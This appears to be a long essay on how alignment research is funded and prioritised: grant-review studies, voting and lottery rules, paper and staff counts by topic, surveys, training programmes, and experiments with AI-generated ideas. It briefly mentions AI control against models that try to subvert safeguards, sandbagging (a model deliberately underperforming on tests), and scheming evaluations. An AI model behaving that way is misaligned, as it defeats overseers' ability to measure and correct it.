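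The researchers measured novelty using the standard keywords that label medical papers. A proposal counted as novel if many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. After adjusting for the applicant's record, the topic and the format of the proposal, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Nearly all of this penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

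This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. The estimate also uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores, and without the adjustments the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, which could be chance. Boudreau and colleagues point out that the penalty generally grew as they adjusted for more things, whereas they would expect it to shrink if some hidden flaw in the novel proposals explained it. That is reasonable, but a sceptic could still distrust an effect that appears only after adjustment. Boudreau and colleagues also could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse bets on average.

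Their result on expertise is firmer, because they did assign reviewers at random. Reviewers whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws. They found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own careers, and the effect did not depend on seniority or gender. Relying only on the closest experts would have moved the average proposal by more than 30 places in the ranking.

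This seems to contradict the finding from medicine that specialists favour the treatments they know best, but both could be true. A probe specialist may think probes are the best approach and still find more to criticise in any particular probe proposal than an outsider would. An alignment funder should therefore avoid sending one proposal to three specialists and its rival to three outsiders, because the rival could score most of a point higher for that reason alone.

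### How far reviewers agree

The United States National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks panels of scientists to judge its grant applications. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues copied this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

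Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. Discussion had brought reviewers in each panel to a shared view, but that view differed between panels assessing the same applications. A funder that saw only one panel would have taken its agreement as evidence that its judgments were sound, much as the organiser of a Delphi study might.

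Researchers seem to expect grant panels to disagree about which proposals to fund. *Can’t We Do Better?* asked them to imagine two panels that each chose 20 proposals from the same 100. More than half expected the panels to disagree on at least half of their choices.

More reviewers would help, though a funder would need a lot of them. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports reliabilities of about 0.2 for a single reviewer in several studies. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *n* reviewers has reliability

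*nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.2, three reviewers reach 0.43, six reach 0.60 and twelve reach 0.75, which researchers commonly call good.

The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Its results are less discouraging about current practice but suggest no easy remedy. Average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Only 3% of the disagreement came from reviewers who consistently disagreed with their colleagues, so replacing those reviewers would achieve little. Reviewers chosen for their expertise disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues think clearer criteria and more structured reviews would bring small gains. They also warn that very high agreement could mean reviewers are too alike to catch one another's mistakes.

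Agreement between reviewers isn't always low. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that experts in a large European programme agreed well even before they discussed the proposals. About three experts scored each proposal separately, then met to settle on a score. The high standard of the proposals may partly explain the agreement, but the programme is hard to compare with the others because the procedures and statistics differ.

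Agreement between reviewers would matter less if their scores predicted good research. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations. A reanalysis found that nearly all of this signal came from the top 2% of scores. Between there and the top 20%, where funders usually draw the line, scores would put a more successful grant ahead of a less successful one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even the top 2% may have gained citations partly because the researchers were already famous. Citations are also a poor measure for alignment, where a widely cited method may not make any model safer.

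### What happens when reviewers see other scores

In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021), 369 reviewers judged 97 proposals in two medical competitions. After reviewers gave a score, the researchers showed most of them a range of invented scores, presented as coming from other reviewers, and let them change their own.

Compared with reviewers who saw scores like their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Lane and colleagues conclude that criticism influences reviewers more than praise does, which would favour proposals with few faults over those with great strengths.

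However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because reviewers who had given a proposal top marks could only see lower scores, and those who had given it very low marks could only see higher ones. Among reviewers with middling scores, who could have seen either, the changes were −0.63 after seeing lower scores and +0.56 after seeing higher ones. That gap could easily be due to chance, although it was wider when the researchers compared scores from the same reviewer. The experiments give much stronger evidence that reviewers move towards their colleagues' scores than that they move further down than up.

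The reviewers' written explanations suggest why a low score might spread. Reviewers who saw lower scores wrote more about the substance of the proposal, mostly its weaknesses. One had given a proposal 5, saw scores of 1–3, and lowered the score to 3 after noticing that the applicants had not controlled for an important influence on their results. The flaw may have been real, but the scores that prompted the change were invented and held no information about the proposal, and a reviewer who looks for flaws in any proposal will probably find one. A funder can avoid prompting this search by letting reviewers exchange reasons before they see any scores.

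### When the average rejects the best idea

Funding agencies usually rank proposals by their average score. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader point out in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that this works against novel ideas, which rarely get high marks from everyone.

Suppose a funder can afford three of these five proposals on the honesty question, and three reviewers have scored them from 1 to 9.

| Proposal | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Mean |
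|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better graders | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Probe | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.3 |
| Check citations | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Second model as critic | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Trick questions | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4.3 |

The proposal on trick questions ranks last by mean score, although it is the only one that got a 9. Its median score is even lower than its mean, at 2. It would have a chance of being funded under three other rules.

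| Rule | What the funder pays for | Trick questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | Better graders, probe, check citations | Rejected |
| Highest single score | Trick questions, better graders, probe | Funded |
| Partial lottery: drop anything that nobody scores 7 or more, fund the best mean, and draw lots for the rest | Better graders and two of probe, check citations and trick questions | Two chances in three |
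| Two places by mean, and one for a proposal that a reviewer would fund alone | Better graders, probe, trick questions | Funded if Reviewer 1 nominates it |

Ranking proposals by their highest single score gives too much power to generous reviewers. If one reviewer gave out 9s freely, that reviewer's favourites would get most of the money. Giving each reviewer a single nomination prevents this, because even a reviewer who likes every proposal can nominate only one.

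For the funder, trick questions are a better bet than checking citations only if an outstanding project is worth more than three times as much as a sound one. This assumes that each of the three reviewers is equally likely to be right about trick questions, so that the project has a one in three chance of being outstanding and is worthless otherwise. Such a large difference in value is often plausible in research, but a nine-point scale hides it, because a 9 looks only slightly better than a 7.

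Partial lotteries have a different justification. If scores between the top 2% and the top 20% barely predict results, choosing at random among proposals near the funding line loses little and saves reviewers from arguing over tenths of a point. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some exploratory grants this way. Lotteries are a fair and quick way to settle close calls, but that doesn't mean they select better research. The argument also doesn't cover the trick questions proposal, because two of the three reviewers placed it well below the line.

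### How alignment funders combine judgements

The Survival and Flourishing Fund already lets a minority of its judges fund a project. It advises funders, mainly Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, on which grants to make. According to its *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, four to twelve judges, called "recommenders", read the applications in each round, and the funder makes the final decision.

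In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process, recommenders draw a curve for each application, rather than scoring it, to show how much good each further dollar would do. They then discuss their reasons and adjust their curves. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much money to entrust to each. A simulation then allocates the money in small steps. At each step, it gives money to the recommender whose next dollar the funder values most, and that money goes to the application whose next dollar the recommender values most. According to the fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, this design favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes.

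The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows the effect. Twelve recommenders worked in three tracks, six in the main track and three in each of the others. The fund also created an artificial recommender by averaging all twelve sets of curves. This artificial recommender accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million the fund recommended. The amounts below are each source's recommendations for three of the recipients.

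| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, a research training programme | $0 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

Of the 88 grants on the published list, 30 drew on one track alone and got nothing from the average. This suggests, but does not prove, that the process funds projects a consensus would have missed. A track contains several people, who may all have liked the same project. The average may also have given nothing because other recommenders had already given enough. The list also does not show whether projects with narrow support did better work.

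To be sure of consideration, an applicant must first win a small "speculation grant" from people chosen by Tallinn or the fund's advisers. More than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund changes its recommenders every round, and in 2026 it added separate rounds for subjects such as animal welfare that it may not have supported before. But nearly all of these choices still depend on one person's money and trust, so the recommenders may differ from one another less than twelve strangers would.

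UK AISI's Alignment Project used a more conventional procedure. Each shortlisted applicant worked with a "research sponsor" for four weeks to improve the full proposal. This probably makes proposals clearer, but it could also make them more alike if sponsors share a view of what good alignment work looks like. UK AISI kept sponsors off the final panel for proposals they had helped with. Each of the project's backers could also score applications by its own criteria, which might let one support a proposal the others disliked.

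Coefficient Giving's staff sort through incoming proposals and also look for work that nobody has proposed. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes placements for trainees with the funder, lists talking to researchers about neglected topics and drafting parts of future calls for proposals after interviewing outside experts. Seeking out unproposed work is the most direct way to fill a gap in a field, provided that the staff notice the gap.

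### A grant round on the honesty question

The following design is for a funder with £4 million, 18 reviewers and about 100 applicants. It combines steps that have some experimental support, but nobody has tested them together.

1. **The call describes a problem.** It poses the honesty team's question, states what would count as success and lists the obstacles, including disputed ones such as Soares's sharp left turn. It suggests no methods, but offers newcomers a phone call. Applicants send two pages, which must name a result that would show their method does not work.

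2. **One reader is enough to keep an application alive.** Two reviewers read each application without the applicant's name. Each reviewer reads about 11 and sends one forward, so there are at most 18 full proposals.

3. **Every proposal gets the same mix of reviewers.** Two work on the method it uses, two on rival methods and two in other fields. The closest experts will probably be the harshest, but they will be equally harsh on everyone.

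4. **Scores and reasons stay sealed.** Reviewers submit both before they can read anyone else's. Each also nominates one proposal to fund even if all the others object.

5. **The panel discusses facts before it sees any totals.** The chair reads out the factual claims from the written reasons, without names or scores, and asks who can check them. Applicants have two days to correct mistakes. Reviewers then score again in private and name the fact behind any change.

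6. **The average decides three-quarters of the money.** The remaining £1 million goes to nominated proposals that missed out. Each gets up to £50,000 for a three-month test, and the funder keeps the rest of the reserve for those that pass. If there are too many nominations, the funder draws lots.

A proposal to use trick questions might fare as follows. Reviewer 2 gave it a 2 because the graders could look up the answers online. The chair reads out this claim, the applicant replies that these graders never look anything up, and Reviewer 2 raises the score to 6. Reviewer 3 also gave it a 2, because they think the model will recognise trick questions and behave well only on those. Nobody can check that in a meeting, so Reviewer 3's score doesn't change. The proposal's mean rises to 5.7, which is still too low, but Reviewer 1's nomination funds a three-month test of whether Reviewer 3 is right.

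If Reviewer 2 had instead known that the graders had seen the questions during training, and the applicant had confirmed it, Reviewer 1 could have withdrawn the nomination and picked something else.

### What could go wrong

The reserve will sometimes fund weak projects because they are different. Several teams working on different methods can help a field, as the network models suggested, but only if the methods have a real chance. Scores predict little near the funding line, but reviewers do seem able to recognise proposals that will do badly, so the risk of funding weak projects remains. The funder should expect more failures from the reserve than from the main fund. It can limit the cost of these failures by paying for the test first. Ten failed tests would use half of the reserve, or an eighth of the whole budget.

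Each of the 18 reviewers would also have to spend about 23 hours, or more than 400 hours in total, assuming 20 minutes for a short application, two hours for a full proposal and a seven-hour meeting. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.2, good reliability would require 12 reviewers for each proposal, twice the six in this plan. A funder with 800 applications, as AISI had, could not do this for all of them. It might do better to draw lots among the short applications that at least one reader liked.

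Applicants may pretend their work is novel wherever originality is a criterion, as it was for the Alignment Project, whose guidance asked for work that goes "beyond incremental improvements". A computer measure like the one Boudreau and colleagues used would be even easier to fool, because an applicant could add an odd pair of keywords. The reserve doesn't reward novelty directly, since an applicant benefits only by convincing an informed reviewer to use their only nomination on the proposal.

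That may tempt reviewers to nominate a friend. Removing names will not reliably prevent this in such a small field, but the funder can bar reviewers from nominating anyone they have recently worked with, and publish each nomination with its reasons and the result of the test. Reviewers may be more careful if they know others will see how their choice turned out. Some may also become more timid, so the funder should judge them on several rounds rather than on a single failure.

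To learn whether any of this helps, a funder could give six of the full proposals to a second panel that works in the usual way. If the two panels chose different projects, the funder could support both sets for three months and compare the tests. Six proposals are too few to show which procedure is better, but several rounds would give alignment funders a useful record.

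## What the record of alignment research shows

The record of alignment research consists of counts of papers and staff, surveys of researchers, and a few attempts to widen or organise the search for solutions. It shows fairly well which approaches researchers work on. It is much weaker evidence of whether they settled on those approaches too early, because paper counts would look the same if researchers had chosen them on clear evidence.

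### Where the papers are

The largest count is *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. It found 2,182 on safety, defined as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Three of its 19 topics made up 72% of these papers: interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (761 papers); red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422); and alignment training (398). Two safety papers picked at random would share a topic about 20% of the time, compared with about 5% if the papers were spread evenly across topics.

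Agent foundations is theoretical research that uses mathematics and philosophy to work out what goals and agency are. It produced about six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% over that period because the rest of the field grew more than fortyfold, which raised the total from 34 papers to 1,282.

Work on understanding models, initially the largest group of topics, also fell, from 56% of safety papers to 33%, while work on attacking, defending and constraining them rose from 18% to 60%. Silva and Oduro connect this shift with the spread of chat models. Researchers may have been responding sensibly to systems that people had started to use, or they may have moved to whatever was easiest to experiment on. About 94% of the papers relied on automated measurements, which fits either explanation.

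Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned with the field's choice of problem, not its methods. A field can settle early on whose harms it considers, even if it searches widely for solutions. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities, although other research documents harm to them from AI systems. These low counts are partly due to Silva and Oduro's definitions, which usually classed social bias in language models as ethics rather than safety. They therefore also checked the wording of 254 papers about race, and only three described racial harm in terms of safety.

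### Three counts of the same field

Other records include work that never reaches a conference. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual map of research agendas, lists preprints and blog posts as well as published papers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates how many people work at each organisation. The table compares the three counts, using totals for the review's whole interpretability section and for the organisations active in 2025.

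| Topic | Conference papers, 2020–25 | Outputs in the 2025 review | Full-time staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 202 | 122 |
| AI control | 2 | 22 | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 10 | 8 |

AI control is research on getting useful work from a model safely even if the model is trying to subvert the safeguards. Interpretability has 380 times as many conference papers as control, but only nine times as many outputs in the review and 11 times as many staff. Much of the work on control appeared outside conferences, so someone who looked only at conferences would conclude that the field had ignored it.

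The staff figures are rough. Each organisation appears in only one category, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company also does other alignment work. Apart Research appears twice. The figures total about 620 people, yet the *Shallow review* estimates that more than 500 work on a single agenda, repeatedly adjusting models to improve their behaviour. Much of the gap between the two counts probably comes from whether they include ordinary training staff at AI companies.

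The *Shallow review* has its own gaps. Its reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and they admit that they mostly capture work that is already easy to write a paper about. A reader from AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected alignment ideas, complained that the titles listed for the company's work were invented. Such errors and omissions matter most to someone looking for neglected ideas, which are often hard to describe and have few papers about them.

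How crowded a topic looks also depends on how a survey defines it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses a broader category of safety than Silva and Oduro do. When Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications, their first screening placed only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers under safety. The *Shallow review* divides interpretability into 14 entries, and its *Methodology* allows an agenda to be defined by shared methods, shared aims or just a group of collaborators.

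Counting assumptions would be more useful for judging premature convergence. Most methods for reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity assume that those beliefs exist in a form people can identify. If that assumption is wrong, several agendas with different names could fail together. None of the three counts captures this, but a workshop could add a column to its list of agendas for the assumption each one most depends on.

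### What researchers give priority to

Surveys can show whether people work on what they think matters. In the IAPS survey, run from December 2024 to March 2025, specialists rated research areas by importance and by how much $10 million over two years would achieve. Nine of the 15 highest-ranked areas involved evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. Evaluations of whether AI can help with weapons of mass destruction ranked second, and evaluations of deception and scheming ranked third.

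Conference papers do not follow this order. Silva and Oduro found that, of 2,182 papers, 14 were on scheming and deception and 11 were on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Some of the missing work appears in company reports, and some may be too sensitive to publish. Still, a topic with many papers is not necessarily the one specialists would choose to expand, because researchers also have to consider what a conference will accept and what they can finish with the computers they have.

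The survey is weak evidence about theory, because the theoretical areas near the bottom of its ranking were mostly general questions about why machine learning works, not agent foundations, and because its question about money favours quick results. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem behind the honesty team's proposed reader, scored 4.25 out of 5 for importance but only 3.25 for likely progress. A respondent could think the problem essential and still expect little progress from two years of work.

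The ranking is also unstable. Only about a tenth of the 515 researchers IAPS invited took part, and they mostly rated areas they knew. The top area, forecasting which abilities will appear as models grow, had three ratings for importance and four for likely progress. If one of the three importance ratings had been "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have fallen from first to sixth. IAPS treats the results as a rough guide.

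AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports on an earlier survey that asked more directly about the range of approaches. Alignment researchers did not think that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well. This supports the critics, although AE Studio has an interest in the answer because it promotes neglected approaches. The researchers were also good at predicting how their colleagues would rate each direction. Knowing what colleagues favour can help researchers avoid crowded topics, but it can also make it easier to follow the crowd.

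### Old complaints about new groups

In the early 2020s, people on alignment research forums complained that new groups kept appearing without new ideas. One commenter thought that nearly every agenda on a recent list was at least five years old. Another writer said that MIRI had long been the default place to donate or apply, and that its secrecy kept others from learning what it had already tried. Others pointed out that a widely read career guide presented newcomers with existing agendas and did not mention starting one. Joining an agenda is much easier than inventing one, so such guidance could narrow a field without anyone intending it.

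Some of this is now out of date. The field growth analysis records that MIRI's technical research closed in 2024, and lists the organisation under advocacy instead. It estimates that the field's technical staff grew from about 300 in 2022 to roughly 600 in 2025. Researchers have also found that training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it misbehave in many other ways, a result known as emergent misalignment. The *Shallow review* calls this a new agenda and lists 17 outputs from it in a year.

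A field that had stopped searching would probably not have reacted so quickly. The speed could also reflect fashion, if those researchers left other questions half answered to join in. To tell the difference, someone would have to find out what they worked on before and why they dropped it.

The old complaint that there were no new agendas was disputed even at the time. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an earlier edition of the map, said that active agendas had "changed completely" in five years. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as new. The commenter who saw no new agendas treated eliciting latent knowledge as another version of Paul Christiano's older work on supervising AI. Someone who counted it separately could conclude from the same research that the field was still changing.

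### When agreement is evidence

Researchers may also have similar agendas because they have each worked out where the difficulty lies. People often attribute this view to John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, based on an interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (Filan, 2022). A forum comment quotes Wentworth as saying that people's views become more alike the longer they are in the field. The quoted example is that Wentworth, Scott Garrabrant and Christiano were all trying to explain abstraction and where human concepts come from, despite starting "from extremely different directions".

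The quoted passage calls the result "convergent evolution" and gives one example, in which three people had reached the same problem. They could still have tried three different solutions to it. The commenter's interpretation, that convergence is generally a good sign, goes further than the passage does.

Such agreement is more reassuring if the researchers made their judgements independently. Suppose two agendas are equally likely to be the better one, and each researcher has a 70% chance of recognising which is better. Each independent vote for an agenda then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. If five researchers all choose the same agenda, the chance that they are right is as follows.

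| How the five chose | Independent judgements | Chance that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| Each worked it out alone | 5 | 98.6% |
| Three followed one mentor, and two worked it out alone | 3 | 92.7% |
| All five followed one mentor | 1 | 70% |

In every row, an outsider sees five people who agree. Real cases fall between these extremes because students argue with their mentors and sometimes leave them.

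Agreement can also grow without anyone changing their mind. For example, 100 newcomers might be spread equally over five agendas, only one of which has many jobs. If 80% of the people on that agenda stay in the field, and 20% of the people on each of the others do, 32 remain. Half of those 32 work on the agenda with many jobs, up from a fifth at the start. A survey of the people who had been in the field longest would then find more agreement than there was among the original newcomers.

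### How to check for independence

A funder that finds five teams using probes could ask each team who trained its leader, what it read before choosing, who funds the work and who is likely to employ its members next. It could then count teams with a strong shared influence as one judgement. It should also ask when each team chose probes, because a funder who likes probes may have picked five teams that had already chosen them independently. In that case, the shared funding resulted from their agreement and did not cause it.

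AI control shows how this might work in practice. According to IAPS, Redwood Research, a nonprofit, developed the idea with money from several philanthropic funders, and Google DeepMind and staff at the UK AI Security Institute later endorsed it. These are different employers with different interests, so their support is stronger evidence than support from three teams at Redwood would be. But they did not arrive at the idea independently. Their endorsement is most informative where they tested control themselves and could have reported that it failed.

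Such tests seem uncommon. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is small, and the same work outlines a study of at least 30 papers. The ten papers also could not have cited replications done after they were published. Even so, someone reading all ten would have little evidence beyond each paper's own results.

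The maps of the field aren't independent of one another either. IAPS based its list of areas mainly on a 2024 review by Anwar and colleagues. The organisers of the first Singapore Consensus used the same review, along with a list from Anthropic. Silva and Oduro then adapted their topics from Anthropic's recommended directions and the Singapore Consensus. Coefficient Giving, which funds alignment research, also paid for the *Shallow review*. None of this suggests bad faith, since it's reasonable to build on earlier maps. But a direction missing from two or three influential lists could be missing from all of these maps, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are complete.

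Safety researchers may find more independent views among AI ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers and found that research on AI safety and research on AI ethics form largely separate networks, with 83.1% "homophily", the tendency of people to connect with their own kind. This separation is usually a drawback, because each side misses what the other knows. But if an ethics researcher and a safety researcher distrust the same honesty test for reasons they reached separately, their agreement is stronger evidence that the test is flawed than agreement between two colleagues.

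### Refine and MATS

Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran an incubator called Refine in 2022 to produce new directions in alignment research. It sought people from a broad range of backgrounds but only partly succeeded, according to a later forum post. Participants spent their first week on reading and exercises about how knowledge grows, then developed their own ideas and published them on set days. For much of the programme, the organisers asked them to produce and revise ideas, and left making those ideas clear to others until later.

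Refine's approach resembles the advice to separate having ideas from judging them. The programme's public output was mostly blog posts. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), published a few weeks after the first cohort finished, the organiser said there were no plans for another. A commenter who had discussed the programme with the organiser had a higher opinion of it, and thought it harsh to judge Refine only by whether it discovered new directions. The commenter expected most successes to be variations on existing ideas, but agreed that the programme had been too short.

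One cohort can't settle that disagreement. If each participant had a one-in-20 chance of finding a new direction, a group of ten would find none about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). An organiser who stopped after one such group would probably abandon a programme that worked as well as anyone could expect. The incubator also had no comparison group, so nobody can say what the participants would have done without it.

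MATS, a research training programme, takes the more conventional approach of placing early-career researchers with established mentors. The researchers usually work within their mentor's area, which saves them months of orientation but ties their first project to the mentor's view of the problem. This arrangement can still lead to new work. IAPS credits the programme with research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and the *Shallow review* now lists sandbagging evaluations as a separate agenda.

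Where scholars work after a fellowship also matters. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which collected answers in February 2026, one person said that most AI safety fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs". That person thought this was fine but wanted the programmes to do more. If this is true, many newcomers will share a mentor and later an employer.

The later careers of MATS scholars cannot show whether the programme narrows or widens the search for solutions, because the people it selects already differ from those it rejects. MATS could test this with a small experiment, randomly choosing half of its scholars to write down three projects before meeting a mentor and comparing both groups' topics a year later. If the scholars who wrote first worked on a wider range of questions, and their work was no worse, the programme could ask everyone to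 write down projects first.

### The Singapore Consensus

The 2025 Singapore Consensus was an attempt to organise the search for solutions rather than widen it. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 100 people from 11 countries attended the meeting on 26 April 2025, from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society. The planning committee had drafted the text from the International AI Safety Report and 13 other sources, including lists by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and participants commented on it over several rounds. The final document sorted research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

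Starting from a draft made it hard to learn what participants would have proposed on their own, as it did at the 2026 meeting. The text also aimed at broad consensus, so readers cannot tell which directions had a few strong supporters.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* made societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and respond to failures and misuse, a fourth main area. The 2025 text had covered it in a short section within the control area. The organisers promoted it because incidents had grown and prevention alone was not enough, so they were at least responding to events. But all eight members of the 2025 planning committee also sat on the 14-member steering committee in 2026, so agreement between the two documents is closer to the same people confirming their view than to an independent opinion.

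Neither meeting compared its procedure with another. Refine and MATS were not designed as controlled tests of the nominal group technique, the Delphi method or structured problem formulation either. Those methods were tested on students, managers and other people outside alignment, so any claim that they would improve an alignment agenda is still an inference.

The organisers of the next Singapore meeting could begin to fill this gap by randomly choosing 20 participants and asking each to list the most important research directions before seeing the draft. The other participants would comment on the draft as usual. People who had not attended could then compare the lists with the draft and the comments, without knowing who wrote what. If the lists added nothing worthwhile to the draft and comments, the organisers could keep their present method with more confidence. If several good directions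 appeared only on the lists, the draft had probably narrowed the discussion.

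## Experiments with AI systems that propose and judge ideas

If 20 participants in the next Singapore meeting all asked the same chatbot for ideas, their lists of research directions could look alike even if they wrote them before seeing the draft. AI systems now suggest ideas, run experiments and judge results, so a group's first proposal may well come from one of them. A popular model can give many teams the same early proposal, whereas a persuasive colleague sways only one meeting. The teams may then mistake one another's choices for independent support. Bowkis and colleagues similarly worry that AI agents doing research may share errors that nobody notices, because the agents share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training processes and data.

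### Better ideas with less variety

A model can raise the average quality of ideas while making the set less varied. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, measured quality and variety separately. They took 200 ideas that MBA students had produced in 2021 for products costing college students $50 or less, and gave GPT-4 the same task. For half of its ideas, they first showed GPT-4 six successful ideas from earlier classes. About 20 college-age people rated how likely they were to buy each product, and another panel rated its novelty. Software then scored how similar in meaning every pair of descriptions was, from near 0 for unrelated ideas to 1 for identical ones.

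| | Students | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with six examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average chance of purchase | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the best 40 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average similarity within the set | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 wrote 35 of the best 40 ideas, but its ideas were about twice as similar to one another as the students' ideas. At least 80% of this gap remained after the researchers had a language model reword all 400 ideas, so most of the gap came from subject matter, not writing style. Giving GPT-4 six examples made its ideas slightly more alike, much as seeing an earlier solution can narrow a person's thinking.

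The lost variety did little harm in this case, because people tended to be less willing to buy the student ideas that differed most from GPT-4's. A similar loss would do more harm to an alignment team if its favourite methods all shared a wrong assumption.

Terwiesch and colleagues found less variety in the models' ideas in three earlier studies too, which used GPT-3 and GPT-4, though the gap ranged from 0.38 to more than five standard deviations. On the product task, most of the later models they tried, released up to February 2025, gave more varied ideas than GPT-4, but none matched the students. The least varied ideas came from o3-mini, one of the newest models, which repeatedly proposed desk organisers.

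### Asking one model again, or asking several

With GPT-4o, asking for one idea in each of several new chats produced much less variety than asking for many ideas in one session. A likely reason is that a model writing a list can avoid repeating earlier ideas, while every new chat starts from the same likely ideas. Seven researchers who each open a new chat and ask for one idea may therefore get similar suggestions. Private idea writing works because the people writing have different knowledge, an advantage that copies of one model lack.

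Using different models worked better. Terwiesch and colleagues pooled 25 ideas each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The pool scored 0.763 for variety (1 minus the average similarity), close to the students' 0.773. On their own, the four models averaged 0.736. Since each idea in the pool shares a source with 24 of the other 99, the average difference between ideas from different models must have been about

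(0.763 − 0.24 × 0.736) ÷ 0.76 = 0.772

which is almost exactly the difference between two student ideas. Some of that may be writing style, which differs between companies' models. The best single model also scored 0.756, so a team that already used it would have gained little from adding the other three.

GPT-4o's ideas also became more varied when the instructions for each session included a different invented persona or a practical constraint, such as a product that folds flat enough for an envelope. Adding a random Shakespeare sonnet to the prompt helped much less. In one of the most successful methods, the model looked for new solutions to problems that students had identified. The honesty team could have each member write down a different failure they have seen in the model's answers, then ask an AI system for ways to detect each one.

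A team can also ask the AI for more ideas. When the number of AI ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, their range became nearly as wide as that of the students' ideas, though they still missed some areas. Someone would then have to choose among 1,000 ideas, and people choose badly even among 50.

### Writing first and consulting a model afterwards

People who work with a model can reject its suggestions, but their ideas still tend to converge. Terwiesch and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which AI help improved creative writing but made it less varied. Meincke and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in data from people who had used ChatGPT for everyday problems, such as thinking of a gift.

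Writing an idea down before consulting a model may not be enough to keep the range of ideas from narrowing. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people wrote a first idea and then refined it with a model. The researchers measured how far each version lay from the average of everyone's first ideas. Refinement narrowed the range when the model led the exchange and when it offered suggestions, but not when the exchange relied on questions. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. Until then, a team that writes first should keep the first versions alongside the refined ones, and ask the model to question an idea before suggesting improvements.

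### AI agents that each hold part of the facts

Like groups of people, groups of AI agents often fail hidden-profile tasks, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling their facts. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested 15 models on 65 such tasks, mostly in groups of four copies of one model. The groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did best, at 67%. On three of the tasks, groups of people chose correctly 39% of the time, compared with 23% for groups of GPT-4.1 agents.

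Longer discussions and larger groups did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1 groups did worse after 20 rounds of discussion than after 15. Groups of three were right 51% of the time and groups of seven were right 2% of the time, although the two group sizes worked on different tasks. The weaker models tended to agree with the first popular option before the unshared facts had come up.

Li and colleagues then changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

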